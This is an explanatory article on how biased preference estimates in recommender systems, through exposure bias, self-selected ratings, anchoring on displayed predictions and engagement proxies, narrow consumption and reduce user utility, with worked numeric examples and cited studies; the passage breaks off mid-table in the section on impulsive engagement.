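# How biased preference estimates in recommender systems narrow what people consume and lower its value to them

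## How recommenders estimate preferences, and how narrowing and utility are measured

A recommender system is software that scores the items in a catalogue for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social media platforms to order the posts in a feed. Each score is a preference estimate, a prediction of how much the user would value the item. Platforms cannot observe that value, so they infer it from past behaviour. But that behaviour depended partly on what earlier recommendations showed people, so estimates based on it can be wrong in ways that more data do not fix. Such errors may steer people towards a narrower range of items and leave them with less value than they could have had.

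### Feedback and scores

Platforms collect two kinds of evidence about taste. Explicit feedback is an opinion the user states, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour the platform records, such as clicks, plays and purchases. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes implicit feedback as the norm on real platforms. It is plentiful because people click and buy anyway, while few stop to rate, but it is also harder to interpret. A one-star rating is a fairly clear sign of dislike, whereas a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it.

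The simplest recommender ranks items by popularity and gives everyone the same list. Content filtering matches an item's attributes, such as a film's genre or actors, against a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering can work from patterns of behaviour across many users, without using attributes. If two people have liked the same ten films and one of them also liked an eleventh, the other will probably like it too.

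Matrix factorisation is the version of collaborative filtering that researchers on this subject use most as a model. It became dominant during the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly empty, with a rating wherever someone has given one. The method describes every user by a short list of numbers, called a vector, and every film by another list of the same length. It adjusts all these numbers until their products match the filled cells as closely as possible. The same products then supply predictions for the empty cells. With p for the user's vector and q for the item's, the score is

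s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

where the dot means: multiply the first numbers together, then the second numbers, and so on, and add up the results. Real systems typically use 20 to 100 numbers per vector, but two are enough to see how it works.

| Film | Film's vector | Score for Ana (2, 1) | Score for Ben (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | 1×2 + 3×0 = 2 |
| Crime caper | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 1×1 + 3×1 = 4 |
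| Thriller | (0, 2) | 2×0 + 1×2 = 2 | 1×0 + 3×2 = 6 |

Ana gets the comedy at the top of her list and Ben gets the thriller. The fitting produces the numbers without labels, though it is natural to read the first as lightness and the second as suspense. An error in one number can affect the scores of many films. Suppose the 1 in Ben's vector should be 4, and is wrong because he has had few chances to watch comedies. His scores should then be 8 for the comedy, 7 for the caper and 6 for the thriller, the reverse of the order he gets. Every other light film in the catalogue will also be too low on his list.

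The product form covers many kinds of recommender. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, write the older methods this way. For popularity ranking, every user's vector is the number 1 and each item's vector is a count of its past uses. For content filtering, the vectors are lists of attribute tags. In the two-tower model, today's standard design, one neural network turns information about the user into a vector and a second does the same for the item. As De Pasquale and colleagues explain, the score is still typically the product of the two vectors.

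### Bias, noise and the feedback loop

An estimate can be wrong because it is noisy or because it is biased. If Ben's true score for the comedy is 8, a noisy system might put it at 5 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, but its errors average out, and with enough data its estimate approaches 8. A biased system puts it at 2 after ten observations and still puts it near 2 after ten thousand. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2017) formally defines an item's score as biased if it fails to converge on the item's true quality even as the number of people who choose the item grows without limit. For example, if only horror fans watch a horror film, its average rating overstates what the general public would think of it, no matter how many more horror fans rate it.

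So the problem comes more from which data the platform has than from how much. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes training data as a skewed snapshot of user preference. De Pasquale and colleagues report that models trained on recorded behaviour can systematically underestimate the value of niche items, items that minority users like, and work by creators who have had little exposure.

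A feedback loop makes the skew hard to correct. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) divides it into three repeating steps: users produce data, the data train the model, and the model determines what users see. In Ben's case, the system underestimates his interest in comedies and fills his screen with thrillers. He watches a few because they are there and he quite likes them. The log records more thrillers, and training on these records reinforces the original estimate. Nothing in the log shows that he would have preferred a comedy. His record now mixes what he likes with what the system showed him. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding, and in their simulations it made users more alike without making them better off.

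### What counts as narrowing

Individual diversity is how varied one user's consumption is. Collective diversity is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread across the catalogue. Homogenisation means that different users' consumption becomes more alike. People might call a fall in either kind of diversity, or a rise in homogenisation, "narrowing", but consumption can narrow in one of these senses while broadening in another. An example with six songs and three listeners, who each play six tracks a week, can show this.

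| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | songs 1, 2 (three plays each) | songs 1, 2, 3 (two plays each) |
| Ben | songs 3, 4 (three plays each) | songs 1, 3, 4 (two plays each) |
| Cal | songs 5, 6 (three plays each) | songs 1, 3, 5 (two plays each) |
| Total plays of songs 1 to 6 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6, 2, 6, 2, 2, 0 |
| Different songs per listener | 2 | 3 |
| Jaccard index of each pair | 0 | 0.5 |
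| Gini coefficient of the catalogue | 0 | 0.39 |

The Jaccard index is the number of items both users have consumed, divided by the number that either has consumed. Before the change, Ana and Ben had no songs in common, so their index was 0. After the change, they have songs 1 and 3 in common out of the four they have played between them, so their index is 2/4, or 0.5.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when all items get equal use and close to 1 when a few take almost everything. *Enhancing the long-term performance of recommender system* (2019) gives a formula that is easy to work by hand. Arrange the N items from least to most popular, call their play counts k₁ to k_N, and compute

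G = 2(1·k₁ + 2·k₂ + … + N·k_N) / (N × total plays) − (N + 1)/N

The counts after the change, in order, are 0, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6. The sum in the bracket is 84, so G = 168/108 − 7/6, or about 0.39. (With only six songs the highest possible value is 0.83.)

Each listener now hears 50% more songs than before. But the three listeners' choices have become much more alike, two songs account for two thirds of all plays, and nobody listens to song 6 anymore, though one person used to. This example is simplified, but the pattern is common enough to have a name, the diversity paradox. In simulations for *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), as users followed recommendations more often, most recommenders made individual consumption more even and collective consumption less even. The reverse can also happen, and *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*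 (2023) notes that high diversity at one level implies nothing about diversity at the other.

Even within one level, results can depend on the choice of measure. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) measures individual diversity by a Gini coefficient over the items a user has consumed, with a lower score counting as more diverse. The coefficient reflects how evenly users divide their plays among those items, but not how many items there are. Ana scores 0 both before and after, although she has gone from two songs to three. A listener who plays one song ten times and five others once each scores 0.5, and so counts as less diverse than someone who only alternates between two songs. A fall in the coefficient may therefore mean that users are spreading their plays more evenly over old favourites rather than exploring, as Barlacchi and colleagues find for one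 of their recommenders.

The Jaccard index also depends on which users are compared. Barlacchi and colleagues average it over all pairs of users. Chaney and colleagues pair each user with the one the system rates as most similar, then subtract the overlap the same two people would have under perfect recommendations. They subtract it because people with the same tastes should consume many of the same things, so only the excess overlap indicates a problem.

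Neither measure accounts for how similar the items are, so three songs by the same band count as much as three songs from different continents. Intra-list diversity does account for this, by averaging the dissimilarity of every pair of items in a list. But researchers usually apply it to the lists a system shows, and users may still choose a narrow range of items from a diverse list.

### Utility, and what stands in for it

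Utility is the value that a user actually gets from an item. Chaney and colleagues split it into a part that the user can foresee and a part that the user discovers only by consuming the item. Without the second part people could pick out their own best items and would have no need of recommendations. User welfare is utility summed or averaged, over one user's consumption or over all users. Regret is the utility that a user loses by consuming the chosen item instead of the best one available. In the model of Schmit and Riquelme, item i has a quality Q_i common to everyone, and user t has a private taste θ_it for it. If user t chooses item a_t, total regret over T users is

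R_T = Σ [ max_i (Q_i + θ_it) − (Q_{a_t} + θ_{a_t,t}) ]

The "best" item here is the best for that particular user, so two people can choose different things and both have zero regret.

None of the diversity measures contains any of this information. Go back to Cal, who gave up song 6 and took up songs 1 and 3. Suppose a play of song 5 is worth 8 to him, song 6 is worth 7, and songs 1 and 3 are worth 4. His week was worth 45 before the change and 32 after it, and his regret rose from 3 to 16. Now suppose instead that songs 1 and 3 were real discoveries, worth 9 each. His week is then worth 52 after the change, and his regret has fallen from 9 to 2. The Jaccard index and the Gini coefficient are identical in the two cases. (Adding up in this way also assumes that the tenth play of a song is as good as the first and that variety has no value of its own, both of which are doubtful.)

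Logs of user behaviour don't record utility, so platforms and researchers use substitutes, most commonly engagement. When X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its feed in January 2026, the system ranked posts by the predicted probability that a user would engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. This treats behaviour as proof of preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, object with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Twitter's feed showed a similar gap between behaviour and preference. Internal tests had found that engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. But when Milli, Carroll and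 colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 users which tweets they wanted to see, the ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. Surveys like this measure utility more closely than clicks do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) documents that some platforms run them, asking users about a single item or a whole session.

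The other substitute is accuracy on held-out data. Researchers hide some of the recorded choices, train a system on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this as the dominant method in research, partly because few academics can run experiments on a live platform. Industry relies on it too. *TGR* (2026), which describes fitting generative models into a production recommender, gives the rule that each new model must at least match the offline metrics of the one it replaces.

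The weakness of this test is that the hidden choices come from the same skewed record as the visible ones. The test usually counts an item without recorded feedback as irrelevant to the user. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of systematic bias, not just noise. If Ben never saw the comedy, a system scores lower for recommending it to him. Chaney and colleagues add that the test favours systems similar to the one running when the platform collected the data.

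Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked dozens of recommenders by held-out accuracy and again by much more complete feedback. The fuller feedback on films came from 51 users of the rating site MovieLens, who judged a large pool of titles. For short videos, it came from the KuaiRec dataset, which records how 1,411 people responded to nearly every one of 3,327 clips. The study compares the two rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On MovieLens, tau was at most 0.43, and the recommender that did best at finding films users were very interested in came no higher than 23rd of 97 on any held-out test. On KuaiRec, tau was between −0.17 and −0.59 under every design, so recommenders that did worse on the fuller feedback tended to rank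 higher on the held-out test. The KuaiRec result needs caution because the videos are not in time order and the study treated watching time as if it were a rating. Watching time is also a measure of engagement, so even the fuller KuaiRec data do not measure utility.

### From biased estimate to lower utility

The worry about biased recommenders is that a biased estimate pushes some items down a user's list, so the user sees a narrower range of items. As a result, the user consumes a narrower range and gets less utility than accurate estimates would have brought.

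Biased estimates don't always narrow consumption or lower utility. A bias that adds two points to every score doesn't change the order of the list, so the user sees the same recommendations. People shown a narrow range may still find other things through friends or a search box. Whether narrower consumption makes users worse off is disputed, and Cal's week could fit either view. Utility can also fall without narrowing, as it would if the system replaced Ben's thrillers with an equally long but far more varied list of films that he doesn't like much.

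## Missing and self-selected data

Most cells in a platform's table of users and items are empty, and not at random. Some are empty because the system never showed the user the item, and others because the user saw it and picked something that looked better. Gaps that the system causes tend to narrow what people consume, while gaps that users cause can lower utility even if consumption stays as varied as before or becomes more varied.

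### Items the system stops showing

Suppose a music service chooses between two playlists for one listener, who would like playlist A 50% of the time and playlist B 60% of the time. The service has played A so often that its estimate of 50% is accurate. B is new, so the service tries it five times. After that, it follows the greedy algorithm, which always plays the playlist with the higher average so far and never plays one just to learn about it.

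On average the listener likes B three times in five, but with a probability of 0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or about 9%, she likes it at most once in five. The estimate for B is then 20% or less, so the service goes back to A and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Two likes in five would also put B's estimate below A's, at 40%, and including that case raises the chance that the service drops B at this point to 32%. Each later recommendation of A gives her 0.1 fewer likes on average than B would, or about 100 fewer over 1,000 recommendations.

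If she instead likes B all five times by chance, the service overestimates it at 100%. It then keeps playing B, and the average soon falls towards 60%. The service therefore corrects its overestimates, but its underestimates can last. This turns ordinary noise into bias. Across many such listeners, the average estimate for B stays below 60% however long the service runs. Researchers call this exposure bias because it comes from what the system exposes users to.

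The playlist problem is a small example of a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, when the set of possible payoffs is finite, the greedy algorithm fails if the problem has a "decoy". A decoy is a false picture of the payoffs that makes an inferior option look best but is right about that option's own payoff. One example is the belief that the listener likes A half the time and B only 20% of the time. This is right about A, so playing A never contradicts it. When a decoy exists, the greedy algorithm has some chance of choosing the inferior option forever, and its expected regret grows linearly with the number of recommendations. Without a decoy, regret grows only logarithmically. There would be no decoy if, for instance, the service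 knew that the two rates add up to 110%, because seeing that the listener likes A 50% of the time would then show that B is better.

Real recommenders have some protection, because they also learn about B from other users and from similar items. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy algorithm succeeds in linear models if the users and situations are diverse enough. It fails in almost every case if the only assumption is that similar situations and items have similar payoffs. They add that the chance of getting stuck may be very small. In one example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the algorithm has at least a 1% chance of missing the best option and an 81% chance of losing nothing after the first tries. A loss like this is easy to overlook in an average, because it affects only a few users, though at every recommendation.

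The usual remedy is to explore deliberately by sometimes showing items with low estimates to learn about them. A platform can't tell from its logs alone how much it would gain from exploring, so it needs an experiment, such as one on under-supplied content on a short-video platform.

### Ratings missing not at random

Many methods for filling in the table of ratings assume that the empty cells are "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed ratings, whether a cell is empty does not depend on the rating that would have gone in it. A method can then ignore why cells are empty, because the probability of the data splits into two factors, one for which cells have ratings and one for what those ratings are, and only the second depends on people's tastes. If people mostly rate things they like, the assumption fails, and a model fitted to the observed ratings alone is biased.

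In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested the assumption that ratings are missing at random, using listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, in 2006. They analysed data from 5,400 people who filled in a survey and rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. About 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. The random songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings than the songs people had rated in normal use. When someone had rated the same song both in normal use and in the random sample, the two ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came from which songs people had rated.

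Using 400 of these listeners, the study estimated how likely an opinion was to end up in LaunchCast's records:

| The listener's rating | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the records contain it | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

If 1,000 listeners would give a song one star and another 1,000 would give it five, the records would hold about 14 of the one-star ratings and 225 of the five-star ratings. The recorded ratings would average 4.8 stars instead of 3.

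The survey suggests that this isn't because people neglect to rate bad songs. When asked about songs they hated, 78% said they rated them "very often", slightly more than the 73% who said so about songs they liked. A more likely reason is that they seldom heard songs they would hate, because listeners' ratings influenced what their stations played. If so, even these voluntary ratings depend on what the system played as well as what listeners chose to rate.

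A model trained on the records in the usual way was wrong by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted ratings of the random songs. With the chances in the table built in, the error fell to 0.71. But when the model had to learn those chances for itself, starting from the study's estimates as a guide, it did much less well. The large gain depended on having a few hundred people rate songs they had not chosen. (The chances are a simple form of propensity, which later correction methods use as weights.)

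Film ratings have a similar skew. In *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, Vernade and Cappé (2015) found that the higher a user rated a film, the more likely the user was to have chosen it. This selection inflates ratings, which does harm only when some items' ratings rise more than others', and there is a reason to expect this.

### The penalty on the top item

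In the model of Schmit and Riquelme, every user sees every item and gives an honest rating to the one he or she chooses. Average ratings mislead people even so. The value of item i to user t is

V_it = Q_i + θ_it + ε_it

For a hotel, the quality Q_i might cover cleanliness and service, and the private taste θ_it might be for a place near the beach or near a conference. The noise ε_it is whatever the traveller discovers only after arriving, and it averages out to zero. Travellers know their own tastes but not the qualities, and the platform doesn't know their tastes. It displays a score s_it for each hotel. The traveller takes the score to be the quality and books

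a_t = the item i with the highest s_it + θ_it

and then reports V as a rating. If the scores equalled the true qualities, everyone would book the right hotel and regret would be zero.

If the platform uses a hotel's average rating as its score, the score tends towards the hotel's quality plus the average taste for it among the people who booked it, as with the horror film that only horror fans watch. That average taste differs from hotel to hotel.

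In a simple example, the Grand hotel has quality 0.7 and the Plaza hotel has quality 0.5. For each hotel, a traveller has a separate 50% chance of a special liking worth 1. The Grand starts at the top of the list.

| Traveller has a special liking for | Share of travellers | Books | Taste for the hotel booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | Grand | 1 |
| The Grand only | 1/4 | Grand | 1 |
| Neither | 1/4 | Grand | 0 |
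| The Plaza only | 1/4 | Plaza | 1 |

People who book the Grand have an average taste for it of 2/3, while everyone who books the Plaza has a taste for it of 1. The Grand's average rating therefore tends to 0.7 + 0.67 = 1.37 and the Plaza's to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the worse hotel ends up with the higher rating. This happens whenever the gap in quality is below 1/3. The Grand's average is lower because people who don't care for either hotel book it by default and give it lower ratings.

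Once the Plaza is on top, it becomes the default. Its average then falls, the Grand's recovers, and the two hotels keep trading places. In the long run, their averages stay close to the same value, which for these numbers means that the Plaza is on top about 15% of the time. Whenever it is, the half of travellers who have no preference between the hotels book the worse one and lose 0.2 each. The average loss is small in this example, at 0.015 per traveller, but the total keeps growing, reaching 150 after 10,000 travellers and 1,500 after 100,000.

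With K items and a probability p of liking each one, the average taste among those who choose the top item is p / (p + (1−p)^K). A share p of all users choose it because they like it, and a share (1−p)^K choose it because they like nothing on the list. Everyone who chooses a lower item likes it, so their average taste is 1. Schmit and Riquelme prove, in their Proposition 1, that regret is linear if the gap in quality between the best two items is smaller than the difference between these averages:

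Q₁ − Q₂ < (1−p)^K / ((1−p)^K + p)

For 100 items and p = 1/50, any gap below 0.86 meets the condition. The average user likes two of the items, but 13% like none, and these users make up most of the top item's audience. The best item can therefore be much better than the second-best and still not stay at the top.

Bandit methods that explore do not solve this. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the score of any item with few ratings. Another, Thompson sampling, ranks items by values drawn at random from the range the data still allow. Both would overcome the playlist problem, because they would give B another chance. But as ratings come in, the bonus and the randomness shrink, and the score approaches the average rating. Proposition 1 covers any method with this property. Giving the Grand more exposure only brings in more ratings from travellers who didn't particularly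 want to stay there.

This bias also does not by itself narrow consumption. With accurate scores, the Grand would get 75% of bookings and the Plaza 25%, but with average ratings as scores, the split is about 68% to 32%. Bookings are spread more evenly, so collective diversity rises, but travellers are worse off. *Reviews and Self-Selection Bias with Operational Implications*, which also assumes that consumers treat the average rating as the quality, finds that self-selection inflates ratings most for niche products.

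That assumption is open to challenge. *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies nearly the same kind of value, with a single product of high or low quality, but its customers understand that earlier buyers selected themselves. If they can see the full history of purchases and reviews, they can correct for this selection and learn the true quality under mild conditions. If they see only a summary, such as an average, learning the true quality requires stronger conditions. The information is therefore not always lost, but few shoppers are likely to do the necessary calculation, and most sites show them the average.

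### Evidence from prizes and nominations

A literary prize, much like a move to the top of a recommendation list, draws in readers who would not otherwise have picked up the book. Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes how Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared Goodreads ratings for 32 pairs of books, each pairing the winner of a major prize with a losing nominee. Winners' ratings fell sharply after the announcement. The researchers used each reader's past ratings in the same genre to predict how much that reader would like a book. The predictions for winners and losers were equal before the announcement but lower for winners afterwards, so the prize had attracted readers with less taste for that kind of book. A backlash against popular books seemed to account for the rest of the fall.

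Ratings may also fall because people's expectations rise. According to HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026), 427 nominated films on MovieLens averaged 3.84 stars before nomination and 3.70 after. In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Michelangelo Rossi and Felix Schleef removed the effect of taste by matching users whose earlier ratings showed similar preferences. Those who rated a film after its nomination still rated it lower than those who had rated it before, especially if they had rated few films. The text of users' comments suggested disappointment. Viewers apparently rate a film partly against what they expected, which Schmit and Riquelme's model leaves out. A high score could therefore lower the top item's ratings in two ways, by attracting people with less taste for it and by raising their expectations.

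### Asking how an item compared with expectations

Schmit and Riquelme propose changing the question that platforms ask. Instead of asking for a rating, a platform could ask how the item compared with what the user expected. In the model a user expects s + θ and gets V, so the answer is

V − (s + θ) = Q − s + ε

Private taste cancels out of the difference between what a person expected and what they got. Suppose the Grand has a quality of 0.7 but a displayed score of 1. A traveller whose special liking for it adds 1 expects 2 and gets 1.7, while a traveller with no special liking expects 1 and gets 0.7. Both report that it fell short by 0.3, and the platform subtracts 0.3 from its displayed score to recover the true quality. The method needs no assumptions about how tastes vary, but it needs people to answer a question, so a platform that learns only from clicks can't use it.

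Schmit and Riquelme did not test the idea on real users. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, report a randomised trial on a large freelancing platform that asked clients almost the same question, with six possible answers from "much worse than I expected" to "beyond what I could have expected". Over 27,156 jobs the average answer was 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 4.59 when the platform asked other clients for a plain number. About 81% of the plain numbers were the top mark, which makes it hard to tell good freelancers from excellent ones. The trial shows that people will answer such a question and that their answers vary usefully, but it doesn't show that the answers are free of private taste, because Garg and Johari's analysis assumes a single ranking of freelancers for all clients.

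If star ratings already reflect disappointment, as the Oscar results suggest, they lie somewhere between an item's value and its value relative to expectations, and a platform cannot easily tell where. The platform could ask users about their expectations beforehand, as *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) did for films they had not yet seen. But that dataset covered only part of the catalogue and had selection bias in who responded.

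### What unbiased feedback can and cannot repair

Schmit and Riquelme prove in Proposition 2 that if the platform obtains unbiased feedback, a simple average is enough to make regret grow logarithmically instead of linearly. Going from a thousand users to a million would then roughly double the total regret instead of multiplying it by a thousand. The platform doesn't need to explore, because users do so when they follow their own tastes. Someone who badly wants a beach hotel will book one despite a poor score, and the platform learns from the result.

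For this to work, tastes must vary a great deal. Qualities and scores lie between 0 and 1. For any item, a user must have some chance γ′ of a taste above 1 and, for each alternative, some chance γ of having no liking for it. A user who has a taste above 1 for the item and no liking for any alternative picks the item even if its score is the lowest possible. With K items, the probability of such a user is at least γ′γ^(K−1), and the limit on regret is inversely proportional to this probability. If γ is one half and there are 50 items, γ^(K−1) is less than one in 500 trillion, so the guarantee means little for all but very small catalogues. The method did much better than this worst case in the paper's simulations, which had 50 items and 5,000 users, with 50 runs for each of four distributions of taste. Under all four distributions, regret grew linearly with ordinary averages and was much lower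 with unbiased ones.

The proof also assumes that users see the whole catalogue. On a real platform they see only a small part of it, which Schmit and Riquelme acknowledge could slow exploration. If average ratings push the Grand off the first page, people who would love it may never find it, and it can end up like playlist B. Self-selection combined with exposure bias would then narrow consumption after all.

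A system can learn from users' choices only if they are also willing to ignore its recommendations. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) models a system that learns only from choices, such as a navigation app that has traffic data but lacks local drivers' knowledge of the roads. Once the app is fairly accurate, drivers follow it even when it is wrong about a road, so their choices no longer reveal what they know and the app learns almost nothing more. Komiyama and Noda propose that the app recommend one of two routes only when it is confident, and otherwise tell drivers that the two look about equally good. In one simulation, this reduced the welfare loss by 99%.

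Schmit and Riquelme also simulated personalised recommenders. They generated a set of choices and ratings, trained a model on it once, and measured the value users got from choosing with the model's scores. One recommender was a linear model with 100 items, which predicted value from known features of each user and item. It did best when trained on data from randomly assigned items, coming close to perfect recommendations. When trained on choices people had made while seeing perfect recommendations, it did little better than no recommendations. Removing private taste from those ratings recovered most of the lost value.

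For matrix factorisation, with 2,000 users and 500 items, random data were again the best, by a wider margin. The model trained on choices made under perfect recommendations was barely better than nothing, even when the ratings were unbiased. Schmit and Riquelme attribute this partly to the sample. Each user had rated 40 items, all of them good choices for that user, so even accurate ratings gave the model little information about the other 460.

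## Ratings that follow predictions and clicks that follow impulse

A platform's records could be misleading even if every user rated every item. A rating may partly repeat the score the system displayed, and a click may reflect temptation rather than what the user values. In simulations, ratings influenced by displayed scores lower the value users get and make their consumption less diverse. Models of impulsive clicking predict lower utility, but not necessarily a narrower range of items.

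### How a predicted rating pulls the user's own

People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those first asked whether it was more or less than 45% guessed lower than those first asked about 65%. A predicted rating such as "we think you would give this film 4.5 stars" could have the same effect.

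Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). An early version of the paper, in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011), gives the details of the first two. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy, which none of them had seen, and rated it from one to five stars. Most also saw the rating that a recommender supposedly expected them to give. The researchers had made this rating up, and it was either 1.5 or 4.5.

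| When the message appeared | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The invented predictions moved ratings by about the same amount whether people saw them before or after the episode, so they seem to affect how people choose a rating rather than how much they enjoy the episode. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so the effect depends on people believing the system is reliable.

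The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants, who each watched a show they hadn't seen before. The researchers showed some participants the system's actual prediction, showed others that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and showed the rest no prediction. They then subtracted the actual prediction from each person's rating. The average difference was 0.40 stars in the raised group, −0.12 in the lowered group, 0.13 in the group that saw the actual prediction, and 0.14 in the group that saw none. Showing an accurate prediction therefore did not bias ratings, so on a real platform the bias would come from errors in the system's predictions.

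In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each person saw predictions distorted by a range of amounts. The effect on their ratings grew in proportion to the distortion. Across their experiments with films, television, songs and jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues estimated that ratings shifted by about 0.35 stars for each star of error in the displayed prediction. The two television experiments imply a smaller shift of around 0.2 stars.

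Predictions also affected what people would pay. In other experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, participants named their own price for digital songs. Adding one star to the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first. Someone who pays more for a song because of an inflated prediction is worse off, even if they buy the same range of songs.

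These results seem to conflict with the evidence from Oscar nominations, where high expectations apparently made viewers harsher. One theory that could reconcile them is that people conform to earlier ratings close to an item's quality and react against ratings far from it. Adomavicius and colleagues note that this still needs testing in laboratory or field experiments. The television results offer it little support, because people did not react against an invented 4.5, even though it was well above the 3.22 given unprompted.

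*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by the same research group, reports that showing predictions graphically biases people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, though no design removed the bias completely. Ranked lists without ratings produced no detectable bias. Anchoring is therefore mainly a problem for platforms that show people numerical predictions and then learn from the ratings they give.

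### When biased ratings train the next model

Suppose a viewer thinks a film deserves three stars, but the system predicts four. If the prediction pulls her rating 35% of the way toward it, she gives the film 3.35 stars on average. The training data then overstate her opinion, and the system looks more accurate than it is, because its recorded error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. If the system had predicted two stars, she probably would not have watched the film, and if she had, her rating of 2.65 would have partly confirmed the mistake.

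Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, simulated the effects of anchoring over time. In the simulation, the system makes imperfect predictions, users' ratings lean towards them, and the system trains on those ratings to make its next predictions. The biased ratings made predictions significantly less accurate, and users consumed items that were less diverse and less relevant to them.

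Larger biases did disproportionate damage. One possible reason is that errors last longer when predictions have a stronger influence on ratings. Suppose a film's prediction starts one star too high, viewers' ratings move some fraction of the way towards it, and the system then replaces its prediction with their average rating. After three rounds, the error is 0.04 stars if the fraction is 0.35 and 0.34 stars if it is 0.7, so doubling the fraction makes the remaining error eight times as large. In this example the error eventually disappears, but a real system keeps making new mistakes, and it may stop showing an item before enough people have rated it to correct the old ones.

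In the simulation, less popular items and items with less distinctive content suffered more. Unpopular items probably suffered more because they have few ratings, so each distorted rating counts for more. An item with many close substitutes may be vulnerable because a small error can rank it below all of them.

An earlier working paper by Zhou and colleagues (2022) also simulated deliberate distortions, like those a platform might introduce to promote certain products. Distorting the predictions for a few items for a short time substantially amplified the damage and had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. This makes sense if the ratings people gave during the promotion stay in the training data after it ends. The published study adds that historical ratings alone are probably not enough to remove the bias. A four-star rating from someone who saw an inflated prediction looks the same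 as one from someone who loved the film.

How much of this happens on real platforms is uncertain. The experiments show that predictions shift ratings, but they mostly measured ratings given right after watching or listening. Adomavicius and colleagues say little research has looked at whether the bias lasts for days or weeks. The evidence for the long-run losses in accuracy, relevance and diversity comes from simulations.

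### More engagement, less utility

Many platforms don't show predicted ratings and learn from clicks and viewing time instead. This avoids anchoring, but it assumes that people choose what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues drop that assumption in a mathematical model where people can act on impulse, like a guest who empties a bowl of chips. The platform in their model is designed only to make users happy, but it still fails because it can measure how long people stay and not what they get out of it.

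Each user in the model has two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
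- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. During the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W because it brings no value and takes up time. Adding the phases together gives

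expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 knows roughly how visits turn out. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

For example, let v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Total items | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
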